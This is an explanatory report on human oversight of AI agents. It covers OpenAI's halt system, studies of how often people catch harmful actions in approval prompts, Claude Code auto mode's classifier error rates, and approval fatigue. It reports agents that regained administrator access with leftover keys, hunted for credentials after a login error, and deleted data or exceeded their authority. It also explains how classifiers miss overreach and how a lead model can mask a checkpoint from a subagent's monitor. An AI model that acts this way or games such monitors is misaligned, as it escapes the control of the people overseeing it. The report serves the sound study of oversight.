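OpenAI has since built a system for this purpose. Its *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that uses a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends the service the identity of the job to be stopped. When the job next requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because permissions are stored temporarily, and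 OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

The system fails closed. If Control Room breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the models refuse requests until it works again. A fault could therefore interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, but that is much better than losing the ability to stop that research.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, presents the halt system as one of several safeguards. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Neither measure involves telling the agents what to work on.

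Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as stealing data, and doesn't by itself end a program that an agent has left running on somebody else's server. In July, the agents also left code and keys in the package store. On July 19, agents using a different research model found them and used them to regain administrator access.

The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. On June 27, OpenAI's staff received an alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let the agents continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. OpenAI's new rules for responders address the decision to stop more directly. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

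## Data on how people approve agent actions

A human checkpoint prevents harm only if a harmful action reaches a person and that person rejects it. The action can reach a person who fails to reject it, as happened with OpenAI's June alert. Several 2026 studies provide data on both steps, mostly for coding agents, where the usual checkpoint is a prompt asking the user to allow a command.

### A formula for the harm that gets through

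The expected number of harmful actions that get past a checkpoint is

$$H = N \times p \times (1 - r \times c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions, $p$ is the share that are harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful actions that the system sends to a person, and $c$ is the chance that the person catches one.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent performs 1,000 actions, of which 0.2% (two) are harmful. If the system asks about every action ($r = 1$), a bored reviewer might catch 30% of the harmful ones, so 1.4 get through on average. If the system asks only about actions that look risky, it might miss a fifth of the harmful ones ($r = 0.8$). But a reviewer with few prompts to read might catch 90% of the harmful actions the system does ask about, so only 0.56 get through on average.

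Asking for approval less often is safer here only because the reviewer becomes much more careful. If the reviewer's catch rate $c$ stayed at 0.3, asking only about risky actions would let through 1.52 harmful actions, slightly more than asking about everything. Asking only about risky actions is safer once $c$ rises above 0.375. The formula also counts all harm equally, whether the agent deletes a scratch file or a database.

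### How often people catch a harmful action

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period measured, so the difference may not reflect a trend.

These rates are weak evidence of whether anyone read the prompts, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of those in the invented example. Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

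To measure $c$, researchers have to know which prompts are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company to work in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many. But about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so people guarding a real database may do better.

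Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are more careful when they have fewer actions to approve. In the study, 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide on all 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide on the other ten, including all seven oversteps. The first group approved 40.3% of the oversteps, and the second approved 46.1%. Having fewer prompts therefore didn't make people noticeably more careful, though 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

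A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the oversteps they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups. Some approvals may have been sensible, since a user can be happy with an action they didn't request. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

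The content of the prompt seems to matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. A conventional prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the reviewer can't see that the file contains raw invoice rows.

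In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt. With the conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. A full log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%, and a summary of the action's consequences reduced it to 24.2%. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. With the summary, volunteers also rejected slightly more safe requests, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that speed, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours, so prompts this detailed are practical only if there are few of them.

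| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions among the prompts | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, after a model's filter | 7 of 10 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence summary | Half | 76% |

The studies used different people and different kinds of harm, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable. But the lowest rate comes from the only experiment in which harmful prompts were rare, as they presumably are in real work. People who see a bad request every minute or two have more reason to keep checking for them.

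People's accounts of their own habits are less informative, because they don't show how carefully anyone reads an approval prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners reported that how closely they check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

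### How many actions reach a person

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any command that runs a programming language such as Python, which amounts to approving almost anything.

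*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

Users also approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from people eventually changing a setting they never liked. People who dislike working with agents may also stop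 using them long before their 750th session.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls made by agents that other companies build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), so people were least often involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot.

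Since August, Anthropic has been making automatic approval the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283. Users can still choose manual approval, but those who keep the default will now see few permission prompts.

### Automatic approval and its errors

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. It allows tools that only read or search, and anything the user's narrower rules permit. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can normally reverse them. It sends everything else, including shell commands and requests to create subagents, to a classifier.

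The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. A fast filter first flags anything suspicious, then a slower stage reasons about the flagged actions. In one case that auto mode is designed to block, an agent got a login error and began searching through settings files for other credentials. This closely resembles the nightly job with the outdated password.

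Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | Overeager actions missed, from 52 real ones | Data thefts missed, from 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to self-correction because it covers agents that exceeded their authority while trying to help. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

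In the invented example, a classifier with these error rates would raise only about six alarms in 1,000 actions. About four would be false, and the rest would catch, on average, 1.7 of the two harmful actions.

The classifier also did much better than the paid testers, blocking 89% of the commands they saw. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review after the classifier would have helped very little.

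Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. The safety system may also flag different kinds of sessions in each mode. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents can work for longer, so outside tests are particularly useful.

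One such test, reported in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave less impressive results. On 682 programming tasks with hidden dangers, agents caused harm 14.8% of the time under auto mode and 19.7% when no approval was required. In another 102 tasks, where the harmful code was inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested its design more than the product customers get.

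The hidden-tool result shows a basic limit of judging commands by their text. A command to clear old build files may delete only those files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a script the classifier hasn't read. Wu and colleagues built an alternative that first runs each command in a disposable copy and shows a model what changed. Their method reduced harm in the hidden-tool tasks to 7.8% and wrongly blocked only 1.0% of matching safe tasks. It would probably have caught the Prisma command that emptied a database, if the copy had included the database. It can't safely test an email or a payment to an outside service.

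Data on other companies' products are scarcer. At Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agent read. With automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and none succeeded against three Claude models. Without review, the rates were 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% for the Claude models. Review helped Codex considerably, but most of the difference between the companies came from the models. The test covered attacks by outsiders, so it provides little evidence about agents that exceed their authority on their own.

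### Supervising by interruption

Anthropic argues that experienced users may supervise better by watching and interrupting than by approving every step, and its data fit this to some extent. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. On this view, people who approve fewer actions by hand are still paying attention and step in when it matters.

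The Decoder, a technology news site, says the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points. Anthropic also breaks down interruptions by users' experience, not by whether the session had automatic approval, so the people who stopped approving by hand may not be the ones who interrupted more.

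The reasons for interrupting are a bigger problem for the argument. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Others already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't count how many did. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

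*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 coding sessions. The developers in these sessions chose to publish their logs, so they may be unusually enthusiastic about agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it.

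Users objected far more often after the agent had finished, following about 46% of prompts. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which a developer can test and rewrite before anyone uses it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 cases of users objecting to something the agent had done. About 90% of these cases took extra effort from users or reduced their trust, without causing irreversible damage. Only 9.33% ended in a visible fix, and 91.49% of those fixes required an explicit correction from the user. People therefore did much of the error correction, usually after the agent had acted.

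Interrupting an agent can be a good way to supervise slow, reversible work, but even a user who is watching probably couldn't react in time to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS.

### How each arrangement loses its checkpoints

When a self-correcting agent finishes a repair before anyone can object, the repair goes ahead without a human check. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's study and 20 seconds in SWE-chat, so a user who looks away briefly may return to a completed repair.

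Auto mode has a less obvious version of this problem, because it gives an agent several chances to get a bad repair approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Claude Code asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so that a false alarm doesn't stop the work. If each of three harmful attempts had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real attempts aren't independent and Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block.

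A central controller is more likely to make human approval ineffective by asking for it too often, since a lead agent with ten subagents can send one person ten streams of prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with each request, and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe. This result comes from a simulation, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It also describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

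A checkpoint written in code, such as a LangGraph interrupt or Amazon's peer-review rule, can guarantee that a person is asked for approval, but not that the person reads the request carefully. With Anthropic's 1,000 agents, it was impractical to ask a person at all.

A lead model can also hide the need for a checkpoint, because its instructions to a subagent look like user requests to the classifier watching that subagent. A repair that the lead invented can then seem fully authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the lead hands it over, and can block it there. It also checks the subagent's actions when the results come back, but can then only add a warning.

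### Which values the data support

| Quantity | Value in the invented example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of actions, $p$ | 0.002 | Unknown in real use |
| Share of harmful actions sent to a person, $r$ | 1 or 0.8 | About 0.8 is plausible if a classifier chooses the prompts; 0 if the user has turned them off |
| Chance of catching one when asked about everything, $c$ | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.17 among Anthropic's testers; 0.45 to 0.76 in small experiments with many harmful prompts |
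| Chance of catching one when asked rarely, $c$ | 0.9 | No experiment found a rate this high |

The comparison is much less encouraging with the testers' results than with the invented numbers. If the system asks about every action and reviewers catch harmful ones at the testers' average rate ($r = 1$, $c = 0.136$), 1.73 of the two harmful actions get through. If it asks only about risky actions and reviewers catch harmful ones at the rate testers achieved early in a session ($r = 0.8$, $c = 0.17$), 1.73 still get through. Fewer prompts would save the reviewer a lot of time without making the system any safer. If a good summary of consequences raised $c$ to 0.76, only 0.78 would get through, but nobody has tested such summaries on reviewers who rarely see a harmful request.

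The harmful share, $p$, is the hardest to estimate. Tang and colleagues classified 10.2% of their cases as overreach, or roughly one for every 12 or 13 sessions. That count leaves out anything the user didn't notice and includes many trivial annoyances. Anthropic can see far more sessions, but its published figures on harm cover only those its safety system had already flagged.

Companies could measure $c$ for their own reviewers more easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. For permission prompts, this could mean occasionally showing a dangerous command that the harness will never run, as Anthropic did with its testers. Reviewers who know about the tests will probably read more carefully, which may raise the measured rate but would also make the checkpoint work better.
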